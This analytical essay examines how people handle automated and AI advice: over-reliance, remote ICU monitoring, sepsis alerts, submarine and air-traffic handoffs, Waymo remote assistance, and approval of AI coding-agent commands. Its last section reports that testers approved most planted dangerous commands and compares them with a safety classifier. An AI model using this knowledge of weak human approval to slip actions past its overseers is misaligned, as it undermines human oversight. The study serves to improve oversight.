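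Deciding before seeing the advice adds the least work for experts who form a judgment anyway, as long as they don't have to type it in. But it removes much of the benefit of advice meant to save them work. None of these forms of friction makes the advice quicker to check, so a busy person may make the required effort and still accept the advice without checking it.

However, time pressure is not the only cause of over-reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted a faulty AI became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated this pattern.

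Confirmation steps may stop working once people get used to them, and so may approval requests from AI agents. The experiments were too short to tell. Participants in the meal experiment answered 12 scored questions with each design, and those in the experiment by Collins and colleagues answered 40 after the quiz. A clinician who confirms 50 choices a day would see more confirmation messages on the first day than any of these participants saw in total.

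Early results with Penda's red pop-ups are not encouraging, since officers often acknowledged a warning and left the problem unresolved. Selective friction should stay effective longer because it interrupts people less often, but only if the software can detect when they need to be interrupted.

A hospital could detect habituation by calculating d′ and c each month from the same expert reviews that can detect alert fatigue. As staff learned to click through a confirmation step, c would drift back towards its old value if the step had first made them more cautious, and d′ would fall if it had made them more discerning.

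### Can online volunteers stand in for experts?

Most of these experiments used online volunteers, who may be less careful than professionals. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because, in more than 55% of the questions, they chose to replace an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Workers who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to finish quickly, so forcing them to slow down may help them more than a doctor who already takes care.

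Experts may gain more in another way, because deciding first helps people keep their correct answers, and experts start with more of them. In the film experiments, participants without AI answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly, whereas a specialist would usually do much better in familiar cases.

However, people who are good at a task aren't necessarily good at judging advice about it. Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences in discrimination or reluctance between people who did well without AI and people who did badly.

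Motivation may also affect how much friction helps. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that friction helped participants more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the share of these participants who correctly chose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement rose from 2% to 11% with friction. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove, so the difference between them may be small.

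Radiology would be a good place to test friction with professionals, because researchers can often check radiologists' readings against biopsies and later scans. They could give the same past scans to three groups of radiologists: one without AI, one that sees the AI's advice immediately, and one that has to decide before seeing it. Comparing all three groups would show whether deciding first changed d′, c or both. The researchers could also record how long each group took, since a hospital would need to know how much time deciding first adds.

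## What changes when one person sees the advice and another acts on it?

In most of the cases so far, the person who saw the advice also made the decision. An employer can instead have one person watch the software and tell a colleague what needs attention. Air traffic controllers work this way when the conflict probe's alerts appear only on the associate's display. The FAA's *Collocation of User Request Evaluation Tool, Traffic Management Advisor* (2004) warned that the two controllers would then need to communicate more and to have clear rules about who does what.

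### What a watcher adds

People who share a room can overhear each other, look at the same screen and settle a question in a few words, but they also interrupt each other. Someone who monitors the advice from elsewhere is interrupted less and can give it steady attention, but has to reach a busy colleague and persuade them without being able to point at a shared screen.

In the first section's worked example, good advice could correct 50 errors and bad advice could turn 30 correct decisions into errors. Suppose a watcher reads 95% of the advice and, like the clinicians, accepts 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad. The watcher can then act directly or phone a clinician, who judges the advice again.

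| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians open 20% of the advice themselves | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Watcher telephones a clinician | 30.4 | 4.6 | 25.8 |
| Watcher acts directly | 38 | 11.4 | 26.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having someone read the advice. Letting the watcher act on it adds little, because the clinician's second opinion blocks almost as many bad suggestions as good ones. But this assumes clinicians take every call and decide for themselves. If they ignore half the calls, the net gain from telephoning falls to 12.9, and letting the watcher act becomes much more valuable. The example also leaves out delay, which can be fatal when a patient is getting worse.

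### Two remote intensive care programmes

In some hospitals, specialist doctors (intensivists) and other staff at a remote centre monitor intensive care patients by camera, microphone and live readings of vital signs. Software alerts them when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Depending on the programme, the remote staff who see the alert either order treatment themselves or contact the staff at the bedside.

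*Association of telemedicine for remote monitoring of intensive care patients with mortality* (Thomas, Lucke and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after six intensive care units in Texas introduced remote monitoring. Local physicians gave the remote team full authority over treatment for only 655 patients. For the rest, the team could intervene only when the patient's life was in danger.

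Lilly, Cody and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Mortality, Length of Stay, and Preventable Complications Among Critically Ill Patients*, studied seven units at a medical centre in Massachusetts, where the remote doctors could care for every patient. Mackintosh, Terblanche and colleagues (2016), in *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care*, write that the remote staff could talk to the bedside team or enter their own orders for tests, treatments and life-support devices. They could also step in when a patient was unstable and the bedside team was slow to respond.

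| | Texas | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 2,034 and 2,108 | 1,529 and 4,761 |
| Patients the remote team had full authority to treat | 31% | All |
| Deaths in hospital, before and after | 12.0% and 9.9% | 13.6% and 11.8% |
| Adjusted effect on deaths in hospital (95% confidence interval) | Relative risk 0.85 (0.71–1.03) | Odds ratio 0.40 (0.31–0.52) |
| Hospital stay | No significant change | 13.3 days before, 9.8 after |

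A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the adjusted results look very different. But the raw death rates fell by similar amounts, 2.1 percentage points in Texas and 1.8 in Massachusetts. Before adjustment, the fall in Texas was statistically significant, and the fall in Massachusetts was just short of significance by a rough calculation. The studies therefore differ almost entirely because of the statistical adjustment, mainly for how ill the patients were.

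That adjustment was very large in Massachusetts. If the odds ratio of 0.40 is accurate, about 25% of the later patients would have died without the programme, compared with the 13.6% of earlier patients who died. The later patients were sicker, but Mackintosh and colleagues describe their laboratory and physiological values as only slightly more abnormal. They also rate the study at high risk of bias. Nobody randomized the order in which units joined, and each unit joined between a day and five months after the previous one. The programme may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the odds ratio suggests.

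The Texas result also looks less like a failure next to a later study of 56 units and almost 119,000 patients, which Mackintosh and colleagues reviewed too. In the later study, the adjusted hazard ratio for death in hospital was 0.84, close to the relative risk of 0.85 in Texas, although the two measures are not identical. It wasn't randomized either, its units had volunteered because they wanted to improve care, and some of its data came from the Massachusetts programme. Still, the Texas study may have been too small to confirm a benefit of ordinary size.

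### Would more authority have saved more patients?

Eric Thomas, who led the Texas study, thinks the remote doctors' authority probably explains the difference, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Patients in ICUs Do Better With Telemedicine* (2011). Remote doctors could care for all of the Massachusetts study's patients at any time, but for only a third of the Texas patients.

If full authority cut deaths by 20% and emergency-only authority had no effect, a programme with full authority over 31% of patients would cut deaths by about 6%, a relative risk of 0.94. The Texas study's confidence interval includes 0.94, but also 0.80 and 1, so the study can neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Comparing the 655 patients under full authority with the others wouldn't settle it, because the local physicians chose which patients to hand over.

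In Texas, the programme was associated with better survival among the sickest patients, but with no improvement or worse outcomes among the less sick. This pattern would make sense if the remote team could act freely only in emergencies. But the sickest patients also have the most to gain from any extra attention, whoever is allowed to act.

In the Massachusetts records, the remote team took part in 24,426 interventions that changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment plan. Remote staff started 98% of these, and bedside staff started only 483, or about one for every ten patients. The remote team would therefore have done little if it had waited for requests. Like the doctors with on-request software, bedside staff seldom asked for help, even though it was available around the clock.

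The bedside team still handled most alerts itself. Each patient set off an average of 6.8 alerts a day for physiological instability, and the bedside team handled about five of these without intervention from the remote team. The remote team seems to have mattered most at night. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.33 among patients admitted after 8 p.m. and 0.79 among those admitted after 8 a.m., and the daytime figure is compatible with no effect. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from having an expert awake and watching rather than from the right to give orders.

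The two programmes also differed in staffing. NEJM Clinician reports that intensivists staffed the Texas centre for 19 hours a day, not 24. In Massachusetts, clinicians from the remote centre also took turns working in the units, so the bedside staff were more likely to know the person giving them instructions.

The Massachusetts hospital had also standardised several preventive treatments a year before the study, as part of a wider effort to improve care. The remote team then checked whether staff were providing them. Pneumonia among patients on ventilators fell from 13% to 1.6%. But Jeremy Kahn, who wrote a commentary on the study, told IEEE Spectrum that specialists at the bedside could improve many of these practices just as easily. Thomas added that the medical intensive care unit at his hospital had gone three years without a case of this kind of pneumonia.

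*ICU Telemedicine Co-Management Methods and Length of Stay* (Hawkins, Lilly and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of authority, because a single remote centre served all the units it compared. In some units, the remote doctors intervened directly and then promptly told the bedside team. In others, they monitored patients and notified the bedside team, and a third group used a mixture of the two. Remote doctors entered the largest share of orders in the units that allowed direct intervention, so their authority differed in practice as well as in policy.

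Adjusted for how ill patients were, the measure of hospital stay was 0.68 with direct intervention, 0.70 with the mixture and 0.83 with monitoring and notifying. The stay was about 18% shorter when remote doctors could act than when they could only notify. The mixture did nearly as well as direct intervention, so a hospital might get most of the gain without giving the remote team full freedom to intervene.

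But the units weren't randomly assigned to these arrangements, and a unit that accepts orders from outside may also cooperate better internally or have more confident nurses. A shorter stay also doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of survival.

*An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* found that deaths fell after a remote programme began, especially among patients at medium and high risk, even though the on-site physician made the final treatment decisions. The study did not adjust for differences between patients, so it is weak evidence that remote care works. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the person monitoring remotely must have authority over treatment for such a programme to help.

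Randomized trials have been less encouraging about remote intensive care as a whole. Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025), in *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, found 26 studies, three of them randomized. Two found no clear difference in deaths in intensive care and the third favoured ordinary care, but the reviewers had very little confidence in any of these results. They found no eligible controlled studies comparing one form of remote intensive care with another, so there is no randomized evidence on how much authority a remote team should have.

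These trials don't directly contradict Lilly and colleagues, because remote care can mean very different things. In TELESCOPE, a Brazilian trial, a remote intensivist led daily rounds by video, but this did not shorten stays in intensive care. According to *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*, the plan for a follow-up trial, this may be partly because of how the hospitals delivered remote care. A doctor who joins only the morning round has little chance to notice a patient deteriorating overnight.

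The effect of formal authority may also depend on whether people accept it. Kahn, Rak and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Intensive Care Unit Telemedicine Effectiveness*, observed and interviewed staff in remote programmes and the units they served. They concluded that effectiveness depended on leadership, on how much staff valued the service, and on organisational features such as how far the unit let the remote team get involved. If so, changing only the rule about who may give orders may help less than the hospital expects.

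### Nurses who telephone the emergency department

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used an intermediary to monitor an AI model's output for its doctors. The model looks for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that, by the hospital's own definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through its emergency department develop sepsis. The developers built the model using data from 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it estimates how likely a patient is to meet the sepsis criteria within the next four hours.

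*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital introduced this program, called Sepsis Watch. Nurses monitored the model's output in a web application and telephoned emergency physicians about patients who seemed to need attention. The application was separate from the physicians' main display, but watching it was the nurses' job.

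In this arrangement, the physician hears about a prediction from a nurse instead of an alert. The nurse has to check the patient's record, decide whether the prediction is plausible, find the right physician and explain the concern. Because the nurse can't order the treatment, the call helps only if the physician takes it seriously, and the physician may have just left the patient's bedside with a different impression. Physicians will tire of a nurse who reports every weak prediction, but calling too rarely will leave patients untreated.

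*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. The department has about 80,000 visits a year, or 219 a day. If the two groups of patients don't overlap and each case takes a nurse 10 minutes (an invented figure), the work takes three and a half hours a day. If every case led to a three-minute call, the physicians would spend a total of about an hour a day on the phone. The hospital uses nurses' time for this work instead of relying on busy physicians to find time for it.

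There is much less evidence on whether patients benefited. The same review credits Sepsis Watch with improving compliance with recommended treatment, but supports this with figures from before the hospital introduced the system, when 62% of patients met the three-hour target for antibiotics and 90% met the target for blood cultures. Those figures show room for improvement, especially with antibiotics, but not that compliance improved. The system did prove dependable in the pilot, running 99.34% of the time.

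Researchers have also tested the model on more than 200,000 visits from another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the predictions remain accurate for different patients, but not whether a physician there would listen to a nurse's call about a prediction. A hospital that copied the model without the nurses would be introducing a different intervention.

Duke could have measured what the nurses' calls added by sending the same predictions straight to physicians on randomly chosen days, then comparing how soon patients got antibiotics on those days and on the others.

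### Two rooms in a submarine

A submerged submarine's crew depend on sonar to know what is around them. Sonar operators detect other vessels, and target motion analysis operators work out where those vessels are and where they are heading. On British submarines, the two groups have traditionally worked in separate rooms, although each needs the other's information. The rooms communicate directly only through the sonar controller and the operations officer.

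Such a link can fail suddenly when work increases. Suppose the operations officer takes 5 seconds to hear and pass on each message, and so can handle 12 a minute. The officer keeps up at 10 messages a minute, but at 15 the backlog grows by three a minute, and after 10 minutes a new report has 30 others ahead of it. Even if the sonar operators did their job perfectly, the people who need their reports would be working from outdated information. In an overview of a series of simulator studies, Roberts says that such bottlenecks delayed critical information.

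Neville Stanton, Aaron Roberts and colleagues tested what happens when these operators sit together. In one study, Stanton and Roberts recorded a team of serving submariners in a combined sound and control room, and compared the results with those from the usual two rooms. The scenarios were returning to periscope depth, operating close to shore and tracking another vessel while submerged. The researchers mapped who spoke to whom, what information the submariners exchanged and which tasks they carried out.

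Crews that sat together generally communicated and completed tasks more efficiently. But when the researchers tried a smaller crew, it found the more demanding scenarios harder. The time saved on passing messages apparently did not make up for the missing people. An organisation that moves its staff into one room so it can save on salaries by employing fewer people could therefore lose the efficiency it gained.

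This was a case study of one team, so the results may reflect its habits or its experience with the scenarios. Stanton and Roberts later tested ten teams returning to periscope depth under high and low demand (*Block off*, 2020). Roberts, Stanton and colleagues also used several teams (*The effects of team co-location and reduced crewing on team communication characteristics*, 2019). *Returning to periscope depth in a circular control room configuration* (Stanton, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the earlier work as showing that seating dependent operators together can relieve the bottleneck.

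These findings come largely from one research group and from simulations, but they are believable because the mechanism is simple. People who can speak directly don't need two busy officers to relay their messages. The benefit of speaking directly should be smaller when the watcher only occasionally has something to report. A nurse who makes seven calls a day doesn't create a queue like the one in the example, so sitting beside the physicians might bring little benefit and more interruptions.

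A team that communicates efficiently can still make the wrong decision. It can pass a mistaken report around quickly, and people who overhear each other may settle on the same wrong interpretation. A watcher in another room might be more likely to form an independent view, which is part of what made the second opinion valuable in the worked example.

### Inside and outside the nuclear control room

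After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry had to decide where to put expert advice. The presidential commission on the accident recommended bringing the latest technology into control rooms. *Safety parameter display system*, a progress statement from the early 1980s, explains that the industry chose to add new technology rather than redesign and rebuild the rooms.

It added a safety parameter display to the control room, along with a new crew member, the shift technical advisor, who used the display alongside the existing crew. It also added a separate technical support centre outside the control room, from which other experts could help during an emergency.

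Each location suits a different kind of help. An advisor in the control room hears the alarms and the operators' conversation, and can ask at once why someone has closed a valve. But the room is noisy in an emergency, and each extra expert adds to the noise. Engineers in a separate centre can spend half an hour on one calculation without getting in the way, as long as they have current information about the plant. A plant can use both, but the operators may then have to reconcile two sets of advice.

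This history is a precedent for the arrangement, not evidence that it works, because it includes no comparison of decisions made with and without the advisor or the centre. Adding an advisor also doesn't make an unreliable display more reliable. An advisor who misread the safety display, as one of its main users did, would pass the mistake on to the operators with an expert's authority.

### Distance, authority or a shared display?

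Distance can't explain why remote care appeared to do better in Massachusetts than in Texas, because the watchers were off-site in both places. It also can't explain the differences Hawkins and colleagues found between units with the same remote centre. Authority explains those differences better, but the evidence comes from units that chose their own arrangements. None of these studies compared a remote watcher with an equally attentive one at the bedside, so they didn't isolate the effect of distance.

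The submarine experiments are better evidence that distance matters, but moving people's seats can also change which screens they see. On British submarines, the officer of the watch, who makes decisions using the picture the team builds, has had to walk between the two rooms to view all the operators' screens. Even in the combined room that Stanton and Roberts tested, the officer couldn't see every screen while seated. In the later circular layout, everyone faced inwards. A scientist working with the UK's defence laboratory told Defence Online that this creates much better conditions for a shared understanding of the situation, and that seating operators who depend on each other together improves the flow of information.

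Researchers can also change the displays without moving the operators. *The Impact of Information Integration in a Simulation of Future Submarine Command* (2021) describes an experiment that gave operators more of the information relevant to their roles on their own displays. If better displays and a direct voice line removed most of the bottleneck, the wall between the rooms was not the main problem. Overhearing would be harder to replace, because people can't ask about a remark they don't know someone made.

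Distance between the person who sees the advice and the person who acts on it probably matters least when the advice is occasional, such as a sepsis warning. Someone has to be watching, and that person needs either the authority to act or a colleague who reliably responds. Sitting together probably matters more when the work requires constant exchanges, because even with a good telephone line, people have to decide what is worth a call.

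A shared display matters in both cases, and authority may be of little use without it. In *Does remote ICU monitoring improve mortality and length of stay?*, Kim reports that the remote doctors in Texas could not see the bedside physicians' orders or progress notes in real time, and had to get the notes by fax once a day. Local physicians had good reason to hesitate to give full authority to someone who might not know what they had ordered an hour earlier.

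## What do team arrangements predict for handoffs between people and AI systems?

A handoff transfers a task, or the responsibility for it, from one person or system to another. Remote intensive care staff and Duke's sepsis nurses make handoffs when they pass a concern to someone who can act on it. An AI system does something similar when it sends an alert or pauses until a person decides. If both kinds of handoff fail for the same reasons, experience with human teams can help predict where handoffs involving AI will fail.

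### What a handoff has to transfer

When a nurse finishing a shift hands over a patient with low blood pressure, the next nurse needs to know where treatment stands, what staff have already tried, what is still uncertain and who is now responsible.

| What the receiver needs | What the nurse might say | What an AI alert usually carries |
|---|---|---|
| State of the task | Her blood pressure is 85 over 50 and falling | A score, a label or a short warning |
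| What people have tried | Two litres of fluid made little difference | Nothing |
| What is uncertain | We don't have the infection test back yet | At most a probability |
| Who is responsible now | You have her, and the senior doctor knows | Nothing |

A short alert can be enough if the receiver already knows the context. A number in an aircraft's label works for a controller who has the traffic in view and is clearly responsible for it, but it would mean little to someone who had just walked into the room. At Duke, the nurse who calls the physician supplies much of the information missing from the sepsis score.

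### What human teams predict

Receivers who can't see what the sender sees are likely to decide more slowly or make more mistakes. The remote doctors in Texas, who got the bedside notes by fax, had this problem. The analogy with AI is strong here because missing information does the same harm whether a colleague or a program left it out.

Team arrangements predict that people will act late or work against each other when authority is unclear. The analogy with teams is weaker here because a colleague who is unsure can ask who should act and can answer for the decision afterwards. Software can't be held responsible, so an organisation has to settle in advance who decides.

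A person who takes handoffs from many senders will probably become a bottleneck when they all need help at once, like the officers who relayed messages between the two rooms of a submarine. The bottleneck may be worse with AI, because copies of the same program are likely to get stuck on the same problem at the same time.

Finally, people who get many needless requests will probably stop reading them closely. This prediction depends little on comparing teammates with AI systems, because the receiver is human in either case and much of the evidence on alert fatigue already comes from automated systems.

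### Advice the controller could not see

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems imminent. It advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller, who could not see this advice, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Kaminski-Morrow, writing for FlightGlobal, calls the contradictory instructions a contributing element in the collision.

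Controllers normally learn of such advice only when a pilot reports it by radio. EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* (2007) describes a project to send it straight to the controller's screen, a capability the German accident investigators had recommended developing. Contractors for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used a mathematical model to estimate that en route controllers learn of the advice an average of 30 seconds after the pilots do. With an automatic message, they would know within 9 seconds in 95% of cases.

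Dehn (2009), in *RADE-1 Experimental Report*, describes a first test in which 30 controllers watched replays of conflicts. When the display included the advice the pilots had received, the controllers remembered that advice better. But they were no better at understanding the geometry of the conflict or judging how the traffic would develop. Seeing another party's advice is therefore only part of having a shared view. However, these controllers were only watching, so they had less reason to work out what would happen next.

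In a second experiment, 12 controllers directed simulated traffic themselves. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) covers 48 runs, half of them with collision-avoidance advice shown on the radar display. Controllers gave two instructions that contradicted the advice, both in runs where the display didn't show it.

Both contradictory instructions occurred in runs without the display, as the shared-view prediction implies, but this is weak evidence. If the display made no difference, both would still fall in those runs one time in four. Six contradictions without the display and none with it would be convincing. But at a rate of two in 24 runs, the researchers would have needed about 72 runs without the display to expect six, and another 72 with it, which is three times the size of the experiment. Aircraft came too close equally often with and without the display.

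The display helped controllers remember what had happened when a pilot's or controller's mistake had caused the conflict. It made no difference when an aircraft had triggered the advice by climbing or descending fast before levelling off. In those cases the aircraft usually keeps to its planned path, so the controller has little need to know about the advice.

The two EUROCONTROL reports disagree about whether the display drew attention away from other aircraft. The experimental report found no sign of this, because controllers responded equally well to unrelated requests from pilots. The close-out report says controllers may have gained their better understanding by attending less to lower-priority traffic. Both could be right, since an aircraft that silently drifts off course doesn't attract attention the way a pilot's voice on the radio does.

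### Who is responsible once the advice appears?

Under international rules, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from other traffic once it leaves its assigned path to follow the collision-avoidance advice, regardless of what the display shows. If the pilot reports this late, the controller won't know that responsibility has shifted and may keep giving instructions.

EUROCONTROL points out that the display could also cause the opposite mistake. If the pilots ignore the advice, the controller may still see it on the screen and assume that someone else is now responsible for the aircraft. For some seconds, nobody would be keeping it separated from other aircraft. A message that advice has been issued doesn't tell the controller whether the pilots are following it, which is what the controller most needs to know.

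Most of the controllers in the first experiment wanted the display for information only, with no new duties. The project proposed a review of the international procedures, but one of the groups it consulted objected, and EUROCONTROL removed the recommendation. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) describes simulations that confirmed the display was feasible but did not firmly establish the best procedure or the effect on safety.

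An organisation that introduces an AI adviser could avoid some of these problems by first writing a rule for whose instruction wins when the adviser and a human supervisor disagree. The rule would need to depend on something both can observe. For example, a controller can hear a pilot report by radio that they have followed the advice, but would have to guess whether an aircraft left its path because of the advice.

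### Two consoles with different settings

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on a border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, describes the crash.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, pushing the lever forward supplied fuel to the engine, and moving it to the middle cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever controlled the camera's iris, and the operator usually left it in the middle.

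During the flight, the pilot's console froze, so he transferred control to the camera console. He was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist, which required moving the camera console's lever forward first. The lever was in the middle, so the camera console shut off the fuel as soon as it took over, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw the drone losing height but didn't know why. Engine readings normally appeared in front of the pilot, but the camera console didn't usually show them in that position because a camera operator had no use for them. Another screen listed them among many warnings, in no order of importance, and every fault set off the same tone. He couldn't tell whether the camera console had frozen too. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly.

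He then handed control to the automation by starting a procedure that made the drone fly a programmed route. The software could fly the route but could not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine. The drone glided along its route until it sank too low for radio contact with the ground station.

This case fits the prediction about shared views well, even though the same man was in charge before and after the transfer. He knew the mission and what had gone wrong with his console, but the position of a lever did not transfer, and he then lacked the display that would have revealed the mistake. A better conversation would not have helped him much, although a second person might have. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reports that the procedures called for a pilot at each console and a technician to help with the checklist. The pilot instead telephoned his former instructor, who was in another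 building.

The crash also supports the prediction about authority. When the drone fell below the airspace reserved for it, the pilot didn't tell air traffic control, and neither side declared an emergency. The NTSB blamed a lack of advance planning about who would do what. But there was no collision, so we can't tell how much difference declaring an emergency promptly would have made.

The official probable cause includes the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but the design deserves at least as much attention. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone stopped in the same way, and that crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers were in different positions. Unlike a longer checklist, this would protect a pilot in a hurry.

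AI agents have settings that can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records between two databases and stops for help after 600. If the person who takes over starts from the beginning, those 600 customers may end up with duplicate records. The software could block the handoff until it had listed the records it had moved, much as the proposed drone console would block a handoff until the levers matched.

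### When a driverless car asks for help

Driverless cars hand off narrower questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to whichever agent is free. The agent replies and returns to the pool, and the car can reject the advice.

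On 12 January 2026, one of these cars approached a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

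The car behaved correctly until it consulted a person. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies, raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and the typical delay from its American centres is about 0.15 seconds, which matters little when the bus and the car are both stationary.

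Losing direct view of the scene could explain the agent's answer, but the NTSB hasn't said what the agent saw. Five drivers at the scene also passed the bus. The agent may have been careless, as some of those drivers presumably were, or may have inferred from the passing traffic that the signals were off. Waymo also measures its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which gives them a reason not to double-check.

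The car's ability to reject advice protects people only if the software still gives weight to its own observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, a "No" from an agent should lower that estimate to about 32%.

signals active, agent wrong = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

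signals inactive, agent right = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

chance that the signals are active = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32%

With a one in three chance that children are crossing, the car should stay where it is and ask another agent. If that agent independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall to about 2%. With a bare yes-or-no question, the agent also can't see the car's own estimate. An agent who knew that the estimate was 90% would have had a reason to look again, although some agents might then just agree with the software.

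### A whole fleet asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so some delays may have come from lost connections.

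We would expect this bottleneck from experience with human teams. If an agent takes 20 seconds to handle a request (an invented figure), a single car waits 20 seconds. If 500 cars request help at once and all 70 agents respond, the last car waits more than two minutes, and cars in other cities wait behind it. A company that staffs for average demand will have too few agents whenever a single event leaves many cars needing help at once.

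A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have needed to move the cars in a particular order. An agent who answers one car's question and then returns to the pool can't see the whole street. An experienced dispatcher with a map might do better, even with a less clear view of each car's surroundings.

Companies can limit the damage by making the handoff less urgent. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless truck company Aurora says its trucks should remain safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. But hundreds of cars that stop safely can still block an ambulance. Zoox, whose reply appears with Aurora's, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, so fewer cars can request help.

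We don't know how often self-driving cars need remote assistance from people, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. This keeps cars moving, but agents may become less careful if their answers rarely matter.

### Approving an AI agent's next step

AI agents that write and run code often stop for approval before they execute a command. This hands one decision to a person, who has to judge whether the command is safe, usually in the middle of other work. The handoff tends to include little context. The prompt shows the command, but not necessarily what the agent has already tried or the reason for running it now.

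In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading.

Like the override rate for hospital alerts, the approval rate alone can't show that, because 97% of the commands may really be harmless. The rate also leaves out the quarter of interactive sessions that start in a mode that skips the prompts, so the people most inclined to approve everything may no longer see the prompts.

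Anthropic's experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that sorts commands into those to allow and those to block. The published totals are enough to fill in a table.

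| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so having them also check its decisions would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

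This is good evidence that people can approve obvious dangers without noticing. But the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own company's data. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace the prompts with the classifier as the default for many customers. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, so we can't compare how well the testers and the classifier told safe commands from dangerous ones.

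Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the worry that people get used to confirmation steps. But if the researchers didn't randomise when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

Users treat plans very differently from single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan contains more of what a handoff should include because it describes the whole task. It also arrives when the user is already thinking about what to do. But users may also reject plans because they want something different, whereas a single command is usually a routine step in work they have already agreed to. To test whether context improves attention, researchers could plant the same dangerous step in a bare command for some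 users and in a short plan for others. They would also need to plant harmless steps that look unusual, to check that people weren't just rejecting more of everything.

Anthropic now has Claude Code ask people for approval less often. Claude Code returns to asking if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, so each request comes with a reason to look carefully. However, someone who hasn't followed the session for an hour knows less about it than someone who has read and approved every step.

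### Where the comparison with human teams breaks down

An AI system can hand over a complete log of its inputs and actions, while a nurse can't pass on everything she noticed during a shift. The log helps investigators more than the person taking over, because an agent that works for three hours may produce thousands of lines, too many to read while a customer's website is down. The receiver still needs a summary, and a language model that writes one may omit something important or get it wrong. But the receiver can check a doubtful line against the log, which is rarely possible with a colleague's memory.

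AI systems also don't get tired. The classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Hospitals need handoffs partly because staff have to go home, but an AI system can keep working on the task. The people who receive its requests do get tired, though, and it may need an answer from them at four in the morning.

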